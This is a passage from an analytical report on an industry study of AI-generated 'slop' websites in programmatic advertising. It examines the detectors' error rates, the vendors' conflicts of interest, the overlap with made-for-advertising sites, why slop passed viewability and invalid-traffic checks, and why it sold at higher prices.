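But the checkers can only remove flags. If the detector missed 30% of the slop instead of 0.6%, they would end up with 91 pages and report 0.9%. They can also make mistakes. If they accepted one in ten of the 415 wrong flags, the estimate would rise to 1.7%, which is outside Mobian's confidence interval. The copy-editors' disagreements suggest that an error rate of one in ten is quite possible.

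TAG mentions human checks only for Mobian's pages. If nobody checked DeepSee's labels, even a few false positives could inflate the measured share. For example, if DeepSee mislabeled sites that receive 1.1% of the clean spending, a true share of 1.3% would be measured as 2.4%.

False positives seem to have been uncommon on known publishers' sites, where TAG found "effectively zero" slop. A detector like Surfer would have flagged about one in 24 of these sites' human-written articles. Perhaps the two companies rarely make this mistake, or the checkers corrected it. They may also have considered a site's reputation, which could have led them to miss slop on respected sites.

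The true share of slop could be much higher than the estimate only if Mobian missed a lot of it, since false positives push the estimate up. For the true share to be 5% of the spending that Mobian examined, it would have had to miss about three-quarters of the slop. That would be a bad failure for a commercial tool, but the language models in the copy-editing study missed about nine-tenths of what the editors called slop.

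### Who gains from the findings

The companies that classified the pages have a commercial interest in the subject. DeepSee offers advertisers a portal for researching publishers, and TAG had already worked with it on MFA sites, according to MediaPost's *DeepSee Offers Research Portal To Help Advertisers Find Valuable Publishers*. *AI slop takes up to 2.4% of programmatic spend* (Fernandez, 2026) points out that DeepSee, Mobian and Fiducia all "sell into the problem they measured". The finding that slop passes the usual quality checks is probably the most useful for their sales, since an advertiser who believes it has a reason to buy another check.

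The study also recommends that publishers get independent certification, and gives the Ethical AI Certification from the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM) as its example. AAM offers the certificate as part of its paid membership for publishers, and promoted both the study and the certificate the day after the study's release. TAG listed no role for AAM in the measurement, so this conflict of interest affects the recommendation more than the percentages.

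Two people involved in the study had earlier called for more openness from companies that classify websites. Rocky Moss, DeepSee's chief executive, said in 2024 that such models always produce some false positives and false negatives, and that selling one without disclosing this is "dishonest", according to Digiday's *What transparency could look like for AI-powered brand safety tech*. Scott Cunningham, who later drafted the slop study, complained that publishers "have no idea how they're being classified", according to Digiday's *A brand safety watchdog wants to galvanize ad tech vendors*. By their own standards, the study should have included error rates and an explanation of its classifications that site owners could contest.

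There is a reasonable case for keeping the exact classification rules private. Chris Kane of Jounce Media told Digiday that publishers had used published MFA guidelines to work out how far they could go without being classified as MFA. But a company can publish its error rates without revealing its rules.

TAG and its partners can also fairly reply that they did more than earlier vendors. DeepSee's own 2025 figures, for example, gave the number of sites but not what advertisers spent on them. The new study is better evidence because two companies applied different methods to actual spending records, people checked one set of flags, and TAG published a confidence interval.

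### What an independent replication would need

Outside researchers could estimate the slop share without a classifier. They could draw 10,000 pages at random, in proportion to the money spent on them, and have people read every one. At a slop share of 1.3%, the sampling error would be about the same as Mobian's. If two people spent two minutes each on every page, the work would take about 670 hours and cost about $27,000 at $40 an hour, the middle of the range that Shaib and colleagues paid their copy-editors.

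The readers should work from written rules, without knowing how DeepSee or Mobian had classified a page. They should record separately whether AI seems to have written the page, whether it is useful, and whether the site exists to sell ads. A third reader could settle disagreements, and the researchers should report how often the first two disagreed. They would also need saved copies of the pages as visitors saw them, because sites change and disappear.

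DeepSee and Mobian could then classify the same 10,000 pages, which would show each company's false positives, the slop it missed, and whether the two flag the same pages. The sample would contain only about 130 slop pages, so the estimate of missed slop would be imprecise. If a company missed 30% of them, the 95% interval would run from about 22% to 38%.

A larger study that does rely on software could follow the method of Visokay and colleagues. They used pages from before 2022 to estimate false positives and labelled test sets to estimate missed AI text, then carried the uncertainty in both into their final intervals. They also let error rates vary between kinds of pages, because one of their detectors produced fewer false positives than another on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites. A slop study would need the same corrections for judgements of value, but pages from before 2022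 cannot supply them because plenty of worthless pages existed before ChatGPT.

Smith and colleagues want a public set of human-labelled pages for brand safety, outside audits, and a way for publishers to appeal. A similar set for slop would let researchers compare tools, and its owners could keep part of it private so that vendors and site operators could not tailor their work to it. The spending records would be harder to get, because Fiducia processes them for the advertisers and a university team could not collect them by crawling the web.

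## How AI slop overlaps with made-for-advertising sites

TAG reported that 88% of the AI slop inventory (ad space) in the study also fell under an older label, made-for-advertising (MFA).

TAG also called slop's share of spending "on par with" the industry's MFA level of 1.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the 88% figure. If slop receives 2.4% of spending and 88% of it is MFA, then MFA sites must receive at least 2.1%. The 1.1% and 2.1% figures can both be right because the ANA's benchmark calculates the MFA share from a different total and excludes some of the money that MFA sites receive.

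### MFA spending since 2023

For its 2023 study, the ANA used a DeepSee list of 4,500 known made-for-advertising (MFA) sites. About 2,200 of them had carried the participants' ads, and the top 500 received 98% of the spending on MFA sites. In the part of the data the team checked, MFA sites accounted for 21% of impressions but 15% of spending, because their ad space was cheaper. All 21 advertisers had bought ads on MFA sites, with shares ranging from 0.13% to 42%.

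Since then the ANA has reported MFA spending in two ways. One is the average or median share of an advertiser's spending that went to MFA sites. The other is a figure from the "cost waterfall", the benchmark's breakdown of where each dollar goes.

| Period of the data | Spending analysed | Median advertiser | Cost waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to January 2023 | $123 million | 10% | 10% |
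| January to May 2024 | $211 million | 0.6% | – |
| April to September 2024 | $235 million | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | $242 million | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| April to June 2025 | $146 million | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| July to September 2025 | $142 million | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| October to December 2025 | $142 million | – | 0.4% |
| January to March 2026 | $160 million | – | 1.1% |

MFA spending fell steeply after 2023 on either measure, but not as steeply as the ANA's summaries suggest. In early 2025 the ANA wrote that it had dropped from 15% to 0.4%. The 15% is the average advertiser's share and the 0.4% comes from the waterfall, where the 2023 figure was 10%. The ANA had also just added connected television to the waterfall, which lowered the MFA share because the benchmark finds MFA only on websites. Meanwhile, the median advertiser's share had risen in two reports running, from 0.6% to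 1.1% and then 2.3%. (The 0.6% is a share of all spending and the other two are shares of web spending, which may explain part of the first rise.)

The averages also hide a split between careful and careless buyers. In the first benchmark figures, from early 2024, the average MFA share was 4%. According to the ANA, 73% of the advertisers were below 2% and averaged 0.5%, while the rest averaged 13%. A year later, a quarter of advertisers still put between 12.9% and 25% of their web spending into MFA sites. In the second quarter of 2025, the highest share was 28.7%, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

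Evidence from outside the benchmark also suggests that the problem persisted. A 2024 Adalytics investigation, *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads*, found hundreds of major brands still advertising on sites that met the trade groups' definition of MFA. One of those sites showed six ads for the broker Charles Schwab. Adalytics did not measure the share of ad spending that went to such sites, so its findings are compatible with a large fall in that share.

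### How the cost waterfall works

Fiducia builds the waterfall by subtracting costs one at a time from the money that enters a demand-side platform. The table shows each step for $1,000 at rates from the first quarter of 2026.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and data fees | $259 | $741 |
| Invalid traffic | $2 | $739 |
| Impressions that could not be measured | $162 | $577 |
| Impressions that were not viewable | $133 | $444 |
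| Impressions on MFA sites | $11 | $433 |

Each impression can drop out of the waterfall only once, and the MFA test comes last. The ANA noted in December 2024 that the MFA figure covers only what is left after the fees and the other tests. If an MFA slideshow loads an ad at the bottom of a page and the visitor never scrolls down to it, Fiducia counts the money spent on that ad as unviewable, not as MFA. The $11 MFA figure therefore understates what advertisers spent on MFA sites.

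This can reverse a comparison between advertisers. In the first quarter of 2026, the better-performing half of the benchmark's advertisers had an MFA share of 1.1%, and the worse-performing half had 0.8%, according to the ANA. But the worse half lost so much money to unmeasurable and unviewable ads that only $329 of every $1,000 reached the MFA test, compared with $551 for the better half. Of the money that reached the test, MFA sites received 2.4% of the worse half's and 2.0% of the better half's.

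The order of the tests also affects the trend. Fiducia counts impressions as MFA only if they first pass the viewability test, and viewability improved sharply between the end of 2025 and the start of 2026, so more impressions could be counted. That improvement alone would have raised the MFA share only from 0.4% to about 0.5%. The rest of the rise to 1.1% must have other causes, such as the buying habits of newcomers to the benchmark or an increase in AI slop.

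The second-quarter MFA figure would help to separate these explanations, but the ANA left it out when it announced that quarter's results in August. The other percentages in the announcement imply that unmeasurable and MFA impressions together took 17.5% of spending, up from 17.3% a quarter earlier. That gives no sign of another jump in MFA spending, though the total could easily hide a change of a few tenths of a point.

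### Why slop can be 2.4% when MFA is 1.1%

The 2.4% is DeepSee's estimate of slop as a share of web spending, while the 1.1% is the MFA share of all spending in the waterfall, including connected television and mobile apps. 1.1% of the benchmark's $160 million is $1.76 million, all of which must have gone to websites because DeepSee's MFA data covers only web domains. Advertisers spent about $68 million on the web, so the MFA share of web spending would be 2.6%, which is large enough to include the 2.1% that is both slop and MFA.

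The ANA has made the same correction. In 2023 it first estimated that MFA sites took $13 billion a year, or 15% of the $88 billion market. In the complete report, it removed $20.3 billion of connected television spending from the market total and lowered the estimate to $10.1 billion.

The converted figure of 2.6% is probably a little too high, because the waterfall seems to contain less television than the full benchmark. In the third quarter of 2025, connected television made up 45.6% of spending. If its share of the waterfall had been as large, excluding it would have raised the MFA figure from 0.5% to 0.9%, but the ANA reported a rise to only 0.7%. The waterfall likely contains less television because Fiducia can include an impression only if it has a matching record from a verification firm, and these records have been harder to get for television. If the same ratio held in early 2026,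 1.1% of the waterfall would be about 1.9% of web spending once apps are also removed. The inputs have only one decimal place, so this figure could easily be off by a few tenths of a point.

At 1.9%, the different totals would not quite explain the conflict, but the order of the tests would. If 77% of MFA impressions passed the earlier tests, which is about the viewability rate TAG found for slop, the $11 in the waterfall would be what remained of about $14 that advertisers paid for MFA impressions. That $14 is 1.9% of the $741 that reached sellers, or between 3.3% and 4.6% of web spending, using the two conversions above.

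The ANA's own reports contain gaps of this kind. In the data from April to September 2024, the waterfall figure for MFA was 1.1% even with television excluded, while the average advertiser spent 6.2% of its web budget on MFA sites. In early 2025, the waterfall figure was 0.4%, but the ANA's figures for the top half of advertisers imply an average of at least 3.8% of web spending. These averages weight small and large advertisers equally, so they can exceed MFA's share of total spending. The ANA warns readers not to compare the waterfall with its figures for individual advertisers.

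The 88% and the 1.1% are consistent, but "on par" is misleading because TAG compared a full count of slop on the web with a partial count of MFA across the web, apps and television. Measured the same way, MFA is probably larger than slop. AAM repeated the comparison when it wrote that the 2.4% puts slop "at the same level" as MFA sites.

Mobian's lower estimate does not remove the problem, because it is also a share of web spending. It is a coincidence that 88% of 1.3% is 1.1%.

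From this comparison, a marketing department could add 1.1% and 2.4% and conclude that it is losing 3.5% of its budget to two separate problems. That would count most of the slop twice. If MFA sites take 2.6% of web spending, only the 12% of slop outside them adds to that figure, bringing the total to about 2.9%.

TAG reported what share of slop is made-for-advertising (MFA), but not what share of MFA is slop. If MFA sites receive between 3.3% and 4.6% of web spending, slop accounts for about half to two-thirds of that spending by DeepSee's estimate, and about a quarter to a third by Mobian's.

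### What the 88% can show

If slop and MFA were unrelated, and MFA sites took 2.6% of web spending, only about 2.6% of slop would be MFA. The 88% overlap is far too large to be chance, but some of it may come from how DeepSee classifies sites.

DeepSee supplied one of the study's two slop labels and, according to Fiducia, the benchmark's MFA label. If the company used some of the same evidence for both, such as cloned layouts or shared seller accounts, a site with one label would be likely to get the other. The overlap therefore doesn't independently confirm that slop sites are MFA sites. A better test would compare the pages Mobian flagged with an MFA list from another company, such as Jounce Media.

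It is also unclear what the 88% is a percentage of. "Inventory" could mean sites, impressions or money, and the three can differ a lot when a few hundred sites earn most of the revenue.

TAG must have left out the MFA test when it graded slop's quality. In the 2026 benchmark reports, an impression on an MFA site cannot count as a "TrueImpression", one that passes every test. Given the overlap, only about 12% of slop could qualify under that rule, yet TAG graded slop as premium more than 70% of the time. Fiducia's glossary also omits the MFA test, defining a TrueImpression as matched, measurable, viewable and free of invalid traffic.

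If DeepSee had labelled these sites as MFA before the ads ran, advertisers could have avoided most slop spending by using information that was already for sale. Those whose ads ran on the sites either weren't blocking MFA sites or were using a list that missed these ones.

### What the other 12% lacks

TAG says the remaining 12% of slop "falls outside existing frameworks" and escapes current tools. Its press release did not describe these sites, but the trade groups' definition of MFA suggests why the tools might miss them. The definition lists reloading ads, paid visitors, a high ratio of ads to content (30% or more on a desktop screen, for example), generic content and a poor, template-based design. Slop nearly always has generic content and often has a templated design, but it does not require heavy advertising or paid visitors. For example, a site could publish 500 machine-written recipes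 a day, put three ordinary ads on each page and get its visitors free from search engines. A reader might recognise the recipes as slop, but a filter that measures ad density and paid traffic would be unlikely to flag the site.

Some of the 12% may be ordinary MFA that the filters missed. Jounce Media found that many MFA sites show few ads to visitors who type in the address, but fill the page with ads for those who arrive from social media, a search engine or a recommendation box. A crawler that goes straight to the page could miss those ads. New sites may also have run ads before anyone checked the sites.

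The amount of money is small. If the 12% refers to spending, it comes to about $98,000 of the $815,000 that DeepSee identified, or 0.3% of the web spending it examined. The same share of the rough worldwide range for all slop, $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion a year, would be between $70 million and $170 million. The amount could grow if MFA filters improve, since operators would have more reason to run fewer ads and keep the cheap text.

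### A form of MFA or a separate problem

The ANA treats slop as a "sub-type" of made-for-advertising (MFA) site. Its 2023 report had already warned that AI was making MFA sites faster, easier and cheaper to produce. On this view, the business model is the same, but AI now writes the content. TAG also says that slop follows the "classic" content farm model. Advertisers can then use the tools they already have, without having to determine whether a person or AI wrote a page.

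The two labels arguably describe different faults. MFA refers to how a site gets visitors and shows them ads, while slop refers to its content. A site can have either fault without the other. The ANA measured its highest MFA share in data from September 2022 to January 2023, when ChatGPT was at most two months old, so people must have produced most of that content without it. The MFA tests also don't suit social media, where people who post AI-generated videos usually control neither the number of ads nor where their viewers come from.

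For websites, the ANA's view fits the evidence better. Even if DeepSee's double role inflated the 88% overlap, the true figure would have to be far lower for most slop spending to fall outside MFA sites. A separate label is still useful for sites that MFA filters miss and for platforms where those filters do not apply, but the study measured very little spending on those sites and none on those platforms.

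## Why AI slop passed the quality checks and cost more

An advertiser with a good MFA list could have avoided most of the slop in the study. One that relied on the industry's standard quality checks could not, because slop did slightly better on them than other web pages. TAG published these comparisons between slop and what it calls "clean" inventory:

| | AI slop | Clean inventory |
|---|---|---|
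| Invalid traffic | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Viewability | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Graded as premium | more than 70% | not in the press release |
| TrueCPM (price per thousand impressions that pass) | $7.08 | $6.15 |

Slop did slightly better than clean inventory in the first two rows. About 5 in every 10,000 impressions on slop pages were invalid, compared with 32 in 10,000 on clean pages. Of the measurable impressions, 77.2% were viewable on slop and 74.9% on clean inventory. Advertisers use these measures to screen out bad ad space, but if the measures worked for that purpose, slop should have done clearly worse.

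### What the checks test

To detect invalid traffic, a verification firm checks whether software loaded the page, using signs such as a request from a data centre or a known bot. A person who clicked on a misleading headline and landed in a slideshow counts as valid traffic. Most slop sites are also MFA sites, which typically pay for their visitors, so their low rate of invalid traffic may just mean that the visitors they paid for were real people.

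A firm can only count the bots it detects, so a low count doesn't prove that there were few bots. Adalytics examined impression records and invoices from Fortune 500 advertisers and found signs that ad tech companies had billed them for ads served to declared bots, which identify themselves openly. Some of those advertisers were spending millions of dollars a year on tools to avoid bots.

The viewability standard comes from the Media Rating Council, a US industry body. A display ad is viewable if at least half of its pixels are on screen for one continuous second, and a video ad needs two seconds. The standard doesn't limit how many other ads surround an ad or how often the same ad repeats. Adalytics documented a visitor who saw 67 Charles Schwab ads on a single MFA page in under ten minutes, all of which could have counted as viewable.

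Iesha White of the Check My Ads Institute, an advertising watchdog, told Digiday that slop sites constantly reload their ad slots and put "sticky" video players in the corner, where they stay on screen while the visitor scrolls. An ad below a long newspaper article doesn't stay in view this way. Slop site owners also have a strong incentive to let the verification firm's code run, while some publishers refuse to allow it.

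AAM, which sells a certificate for publishers, wrote that slop is often "engineered to pass through verification filters". In Business Insider's *Now that's what I call an insight* (2026), TAG's chief executive, Mike Zaneis, compared slop to a fake Hermès bag that looks real at first glance. The comparison is a little unfair to the checks, because most of these slop impressions really were viewable and most of the visitors were probably human. The checks can accurately measure whether an ad reached a person's screen, but they are useless for judging the page around it because they don't take its content into account.

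TAG suggests that buyers treat high viewability and low invalid traffic on templated sites as a red flag. Buyers applying this rule would have to rely almost entirely on the template, because a viewability gap of 2.3 percentage points is far too small to tell one site from another.

### What "clean" and "premium" probably mean

TAG defined neither word in its press release. Business Insider described clean supply as media that is measurable, fraud-free and viewable, but a quarter of the measurable impressions in the comparison group were not viewable. "Clean" more likely means all web inventory that DeepSee or Mobian did not classify as slop. TAG may also have removed other MFA sites from the group, though those sites receive too little of the money to change the group's averages much.

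TAG probably uses "premium" for an impression that passed every test, which Fiducia calls a TrueImpression. That would explain why slop was viewable 77.2% of the time but premium only "more than 70%" of the time once TAG accounted for measurability. If so, the grade is less impressive than it sounds, because the ANA reported that 72.8% of the median advertiser's web and mobile impressions were TrueImpressions in the third quarter of 2025.

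The result is easy to misread because "premium" has other meanings in advertising. According to AdExchanger's *AI Is Redefining Premium Content*, the word used to refer to production value and is becoming a synonym for user engagement. TAG's grade does not seem to measure either.

### From TrueCPM to the price advertisers paid

Fiducia's *TrueKPI framework* defines TrueCPM as total ad spending divided by the number of TrueImpressions, times 1,000. This is the same as

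TrueCPM = CPM / share of impressions that pass

In Fiducia's example, an advertiser spends $50,000 on 10 million impressions, a CPM of $5.00. Only 7 million pass, so the TrueCPM is $5.00 / 0.7, or $7.14. In the ANA's analogy, ten apples cost $10 and four are bad, so each good one costs $1.67.

The formula also works backwards. An impression passes if it is measurable, valid and viewable, so multiplying the TrueCPM by those three rates gives the CPM. If slop and clean inventory were equally measurable, that rate cancels out of the comparison:

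(7.08 × 0.9995 × 0.772) / (6.15 × 0.9968 × 0.749) ≈ 1.19

Advertisers paid 15% more for a slop impression that passed the quality checks, and about 19% more for a slop impression of any kind. TAG's summary on the study's download page also lists "higher CPMs" among slop's attractions.

The comparison assumes that slop and clean inventory were equally measurable, but the published numbers limit how wrong that assumption can be. If "premium" means passing every test and exactly 70% of slop passed, then 91% of slop was measurable and its CPM was $4.96. Clean inventory's CPM was at most $4.59, even if every impression was measurable. So slop's CPM was at least 8% higher, even without equal measurability.

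The gap could also be much wider. Mobian examined a subset of the data, 4.45 billion impressions bought for $14.84 million, at an average CPM of $3.33. If TAG's prices come from that subset, only about 72% of clean inventory was measurable, and slop cost at least 49% more.

| Assumption | Slop CPM | Clean CPM | Slop costs more by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fully measurable | $5.46 | $4.59 | 19% |
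| Slop 91% measurable, clean 100% | $4.96 | $4.59 | 8% |
| Slop 91% measurable, clean 72% | $4.96 | $3.32 | 49% |

All of this assumes that TAG left out the benchmark's MFA test, as it must have done to grade most slop as premium. Fiducia treats that test as optional, and the ANA's report for early 2025 still left it out of the definition of a TrueImpression.

Including the MFA test would raise slop's TrueCPM from $7.08 to roughly $59 ($7.08 / 0.12). This estimate treats the 88% as a share of impressions and assumes that slop on MFA sites had the same prices and scores as other slop. The $7.08 also isn't comparable with the market-wide TrueCPM of $6.47 that the ANA reported for the same quarter, because the ANA's figure excludes MFA impressions and includes television.

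### Did the high scores cause the high price?

TAG wrote that slop sold at higher prices "due to those high scores", and PPC Land reported that the scores "feed into pricing". TAG's press release contains no test of this claim, and the arithmetic gives reason to doubt it.

Better scores lower the TrueCPM at a given CPM, because the advertiser gets more good impressions for the same money. If slop had sold at the same CPM as clean inventory and been equally measurable, its TrueCPM would have been $5.95, less than the $6.15 for clean inventory. Its actual TrueCPM was $7.08, so advertisers must have bid more for it.

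Some advertisers might well bid more for a better score, but the scores differed very little. An advertiser willing to pay only for impressions that pass the quality checks would have paid 3.3% more for slop, or about 15 cents per thousand impressions. The actual CPM gap, with equal measurability, was 87 cents.

Cutoffs could make a small difference in viewability have a larger effect on price. Suppose many buyers refuse any site with viewability below 70%. A site at 71% then attracts many more bidders than a site at 69%, so its auction price is higher. If slop sites cluster just above the common cutoffs, TAG could be right about the cause, but the averages of 77.2% and 74.9% don't show whether they do.

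The ANA's experience with MFA sites also counts against TAG's explanation. *New Benchmark Shows We're Making Progress* (Duggan, 2024), written for the ANA, reported that MFA sites looked good on viewability, invalid traffic and video completion, but that their CPMs were generally 25% lower. Slop is mostly MFA, so on that evidence it should have been cheap even with good scores.

The reason for the change is unclear. The ANA's 2023 study had 21 advertisers and the benchmark for the first quarter of 2026 had 66, so the buyers are largely different. Advertisers have also blocked many MFA sites since 2023, perhaps starting with the cheapest and most blatant. But the 12% of slop outside the MFA category also cost more per verified impression than clean supply, according to TAG, which didn't say how much more.

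Ostwal wrote in Adweek, more carefully than TAG, that advertisers pay more for slop than for legitimate publishers "in some cases". A difference between two averages can't establish more than that.

### Other reasons slop might score well and cost more

The benchmark's records contain only the ads that ran. Advertisers' filters may have already blocked the worst slop sites, in which case the checks do catch plenty of slop and the study measured only the sites that passed. For example, if half of a set of equal-sized slop sites had viewability of 77% and half had 45%, the true average would be 61%. Buyers who refuse anything below 60% would buy only from the first half, so the slop in their records would average 77%. The same buyers may exempt well-known publishers from the cutoff, which would leave pages with low viewability in the clean group.

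This is probably the best explanation for the scores. It is a less convincing explanation for the higher price, unless the sites that pass the filters also reach advertisers who bid more.

Paying for visitors could explain both why AI slop sites passed the quality checks and why their ads cost more. Advertisers bid on the person as well as the page, so a shoe company will pay extra to reach someone who looked at running shoes yesterday, even if that person is now on an AI slop site. A site owner who pays for visitors can choose the kind that advertisers value most, such as adults in rich countries, and so has more control over the site's audience than a newspaper does.

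The ad format could have a similar effect. A video player that follows the visitor down the page tends to stay in view, and video ads usually cost more than banners, so the player would raise both viewability and price without either causing the other. A small difference in the share of video ads would be enough to produce the whole 87-cent gap. If banners cost $4 per thousand impressions and video ads $12 (invented prices), video would need to make up 18% of slop impressions and 7% of clean ones.

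Private deals may also help explain why slop cost more. In the third quarter of 2025, the ANA's web and mobile CPM was $7.73 in private deals and $3.48 in the open marketplace. At those prices, slop would cost 87 cents more per thousand impressions than clean inventory if the share of impressions sold through private deals were about 20 percentage points higher for slop. That would weaken sellers' claim that private deals are the safer choice.

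The price gap may exist even if no advertiser paid extra for slop, because the advertisers that paid more for all their impressions may also have bought more slop. Suppose two advertisers buy the same number of impressions, and each pays one price for slop and clean impressions alike. One pays $4 per thousand, and 1% of its impressions are slop. The other pays $7 per thousand, and 10% are slop. Across both advertisers, slop impressions cost an average of $6.73 per thousand and clean ones $5.43, a gap of 24%.

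The mix of buyers could well explain slop's higher price in the benchmark, where slop's share of spending varied from 0.11% to 13.84% between advertisers. In the first quarter of 2026, the worse-performing half of advertisers paid an average CPM of $7.40, against $5.45 for the better half. In the second quarter, the worse-performing half paid less, at $6.55 against $7.90, according to the ANA. (These averages include television, so the pattern for web pages may differ.) Repeating the slop comparison on second-quarter data would be an easy way to test this explanation. If slop no longer cost more in that quarter, the mix of buyers would be the likely cause.

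Fiducia could make a better comparison with the records it already has by matching slop and clean impressions that the same advertiser bought on the same day, in the same format and through the same kind of deal. If the gap in CPM shrank to about 3%, the scores could plausibly explain the remaining gap. Fiducia could test TAG's claim directly by checking whether sites' prices rose after their viewability improved. Studying the effect of filters is harder because it requires the demand-side platforms' records of the ad space that buyers turned down.

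### Whether the ads worked

None of the four comparisons covers what happens after an ad appears on a screen. Forrester's *Adtech Is Losing The Plot On Made-For-Arbitrage (MFA) Sites* (2024) argues that advertisers should care whether a display ad might get a suitable customer's attention, not why someone made the page. That's a fair point, since a person scrolling through a worthless slideshow can still need running shoes, and many respectable news sites are crowded with ads too. But by that standard, the case for or against slop depends on evidence about attention and sales, and there is very little of it.

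White told Digiday that marketers struggle to explain to a finance chief why a campaign got a high click rate but no additional sales. She was describing her experience and gave no measurements.

PPC Land reported that Integral Ad Science (IAS) found a "49% higher success rate" on non-slop inventory. IAS published the figure in connection with a product for avoiding slop, which went on general sale in May 2026 and at the time covered only English-language text on the open web. IAS was selling the product, so it had an obvious reason to publish a large number. PPC Land's article on the TAG study did not say what counted as a success, how many campaigns IAS compared, or whether it had assigned ads to the two kinds of page at random. If it had not, the difference may have arisen because the advertisers that avoided slop were better at choosing their customers.

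If the 49% did apply to sales per verified impression, an advertiser buying slop would pay 15% more for each impression and need 49% more impressions to make a sale, so each sale would cost about 70% more (1.15 × 1.49 = 1.71). That assumption is very uncertain, so the estimate isn't reliable enough to use in a budget.

The other available test concerns video. Zefr, which sells tools for choosing what content ads appear beside, ran it with OM Media Trials, the research arm of the advertising group Omnicom Media. *AI Slop Or Not?* surveyed a nationally representative online panel of adults in the United States and Canada who used a popular video platform at least weekly, asking them about brands after they had seen the material. The study covered several types of AI content, not only slop, and measured opinions of brands, not purchases. BriefGlance's *Beyond 'AI Slop'* reports that the study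 concluded that avoiding all AI-generated content would limit advertisers and make them miss opportunities. Both this result and the IAS one support what the company behind the test sells, which is slop avoidance for IAS and finer control over ad placement for Zefr.

Advertisers increasingly leave these choices to software, so a poor measure can waste more of their money. EMARKETER's *AI slop exposes a blind spot in programmatic advertising* (2026) raises the possibility that automated systems are choosing the wrong inventory because slop scores well. Software that maximises viewability would tend to favour slop, but software that minimises TrueCPM, which the ANA calls advertisers' "north star", would tend to avoid it at the prices in the study. It would do so only because slop happened to be expensive. If slop sites cut their prices by 13%, their average TrueCPM would match that of clean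 inventory.

Zaneis told Business Insider that marketers should rely less on single metrics such as viewability and use "mixed models" instead. He probably meant marketing mix models, which estimate how sales respond to spending on each type of advertising. These models are useful for choosing between television and search ads, but slop's share of spending is too small for them to detect its effect. Even if slop ads sold nothing, moving 2.4% of a web budget to better pages would raise the sales from that budget by only about 2.5%, which would be too small to distinguish from normal weekly variation.

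An experiment on the slop pages would be more informative. The shoe company could show its ad to a random half of the visitors it reaches there and a charity's ad to the other half, then compare how many in each half buy shoes. Suppose 50 in every 100,000 would have bought them anyway and the ad raises that to 60. The company would need about 860,000 visitors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The ad space would cost about $9,400 in total, at one ad per visitor and a CPM of $5.46.

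## Where the ads ran and who makes the sites

A shoe company planning such an experiment would first have to find out how much slop it buys, because the amount varies too widely between advertisers for the study's averages to help much. TAG found that slop made up between 0.11% and 13.84% of an advertiser's spending. DeepSee classified $33.97 million of web spending, or about $515,000 for each of the benchmark's 66 advertisers. An advertiser spending that average amount would have spent about $570 on slop in three months at the lowest rate and $71,000 at the highest.

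Advertisers at the highest figure, 13.84%, could account for at most 17% of the spending, even if every other advertiser was at 0.11%. A larger share would push the overall figure above 2.4%. The 13.84% may come from a single company with a small web budget. TAG gave no median in its press release, so the typical advertiser's share is unknown.

Buying from more sites probably exposes advertisers to more slop, but it is unlikely to explain much of the 126-fold difference in exposure. In the first quarter of 2026, the worse-performing half of the benchmark's advertisers used 67,049 domains and apps, about twice the better half's 32,998, according to the ANA. But the two halves put similar shares of their money into MFA sites, where most slop appears. How carefully a company blocks MFA sites is a likelier cause of the difference.

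### Unknown sites and smaller exchanges

Slop made up 3.7% of impressions on what TAG calls unknown domains, or about 1 in 27. Known publishers had effectively none.

These figures give a rough idea of how much advertising runs on unknown domains. Slop took 1.3% to 2.4% of spending but only about 1.1% to 2.0% of impressions, because its ads cost roughly 19% more. If all of it ran on unknown domains, those domains must have carried between 30% and 55% of impressions. In the ANA's 2023 study, everything outside the 3,000 biggest sites carried only 14%. So "unknown" probably means unfamiliar rather than small, since an MFA site can sell a very large number of ads without being well known.

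For every slop impression that advertisers bought on unknown domains, they bought 26 that were not slop, presumably including some on good local news sites and hobby blogs.

TAG also found higher rates, of 4% to 8%, on smaller exchanges and those that specialise in native ads, which imitate the content around them (as in "recommended for you" boxes). It reported "single-digit rates" for large, established exchanges. That range includes 4% to 8%, but the overall average implies that most of the large exchanges were well below 4%.

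Large exchanges can account for more of the spending on slop than small ones even if their rate is lower. For example, if the smaller and native exchanges handled 10% of all spending and 6% of that went to slop, the large exchanges would need a rate of 2.0% for the overall rate to be 2.4%. They would then account for three-quarters of the spending on slop.

TAG's press release did not name any exchanges, but Adalytics did in its 2024 investigation of MFA sites. On one page it found Hershey's ads that came through Amazon's buying platform, next to ads sold through OpenX, Magnite, Index Exchange, PubMatic and several others. It also found a Ford ad bought by the trading desk of GroupM, an agency group that has announced its own protections against MFA sites. Big intermediaries clearly sold some of this ad space, though a few screenshots are not enough to determine how much.

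### What the slop sites publish

The study identified 11,552 slop domains, which usually covered parenting, travel, recipes, hairstyles, personal finance and how-to advice. These subjects suit mass production because an article on packing a suitcase, for example, doesn't go out of date, needs no reporting and is unlikely to upset an advertiser. TAG also found fabricated viral stories, "revenge fables" and posts that used AI-generated pictures to provoke a reaction. The owners mass-produced this material across near-identical sites.

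An example from NewsGuard shows the kind of advertiser that can end up paying for such content. In October 2025, an AI content farm called News 24 published an invented story that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. The page carried ads for Expedia, AT&T, YouTube, Priceline, Hotels.com, Skechers and GoDaddy. NewsGuard used the example to promote a data feed for avoiding such sites, but the companies it named can check the claim.

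The benchmark's advertisers spent about $815,000 on slop sites by DeepSee's count, an average of $71 per domain over three months if all 11,552 domains carried their ads. The spending was probably much less evenly distributed. If it was as concentrated as MFA spending was in 2023, when fewer than a quarter of the sites received 98% of the money, roughly 2,600 domains received about $300 each and the other 8,900 received less than $2 each.

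Other advertisers also buy ads on these sites, so the sites' total income is higher. If the 11,552 domains received all of the $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion a year in the rough worldwide estimate, they would average $50,000 to $120,000 each before fees. That average is certainly too high, because other slop sites must receive some of the money.

### Why a template is weak proof

Templated inventory makes up 30.0% of slop but only 1.2% of clean inventory. Most templated inventory is still clean because slop is such a small share of the total. TAG's press release does not define "templated", which may refer to groups of sites with nearly identical pages.

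If *s* is slop's overall share, then

share of templated inventory that is slop = 0.300*s* / (0.300*s* + 0.012(1 − *s*))

The table applies this to $100,000 of web spending at DeepSee's estimate of 2.4%, treating TAG's percentages as shares of spending.

| | Slop | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templated sites | $720 | $1,171 | $1,891 |
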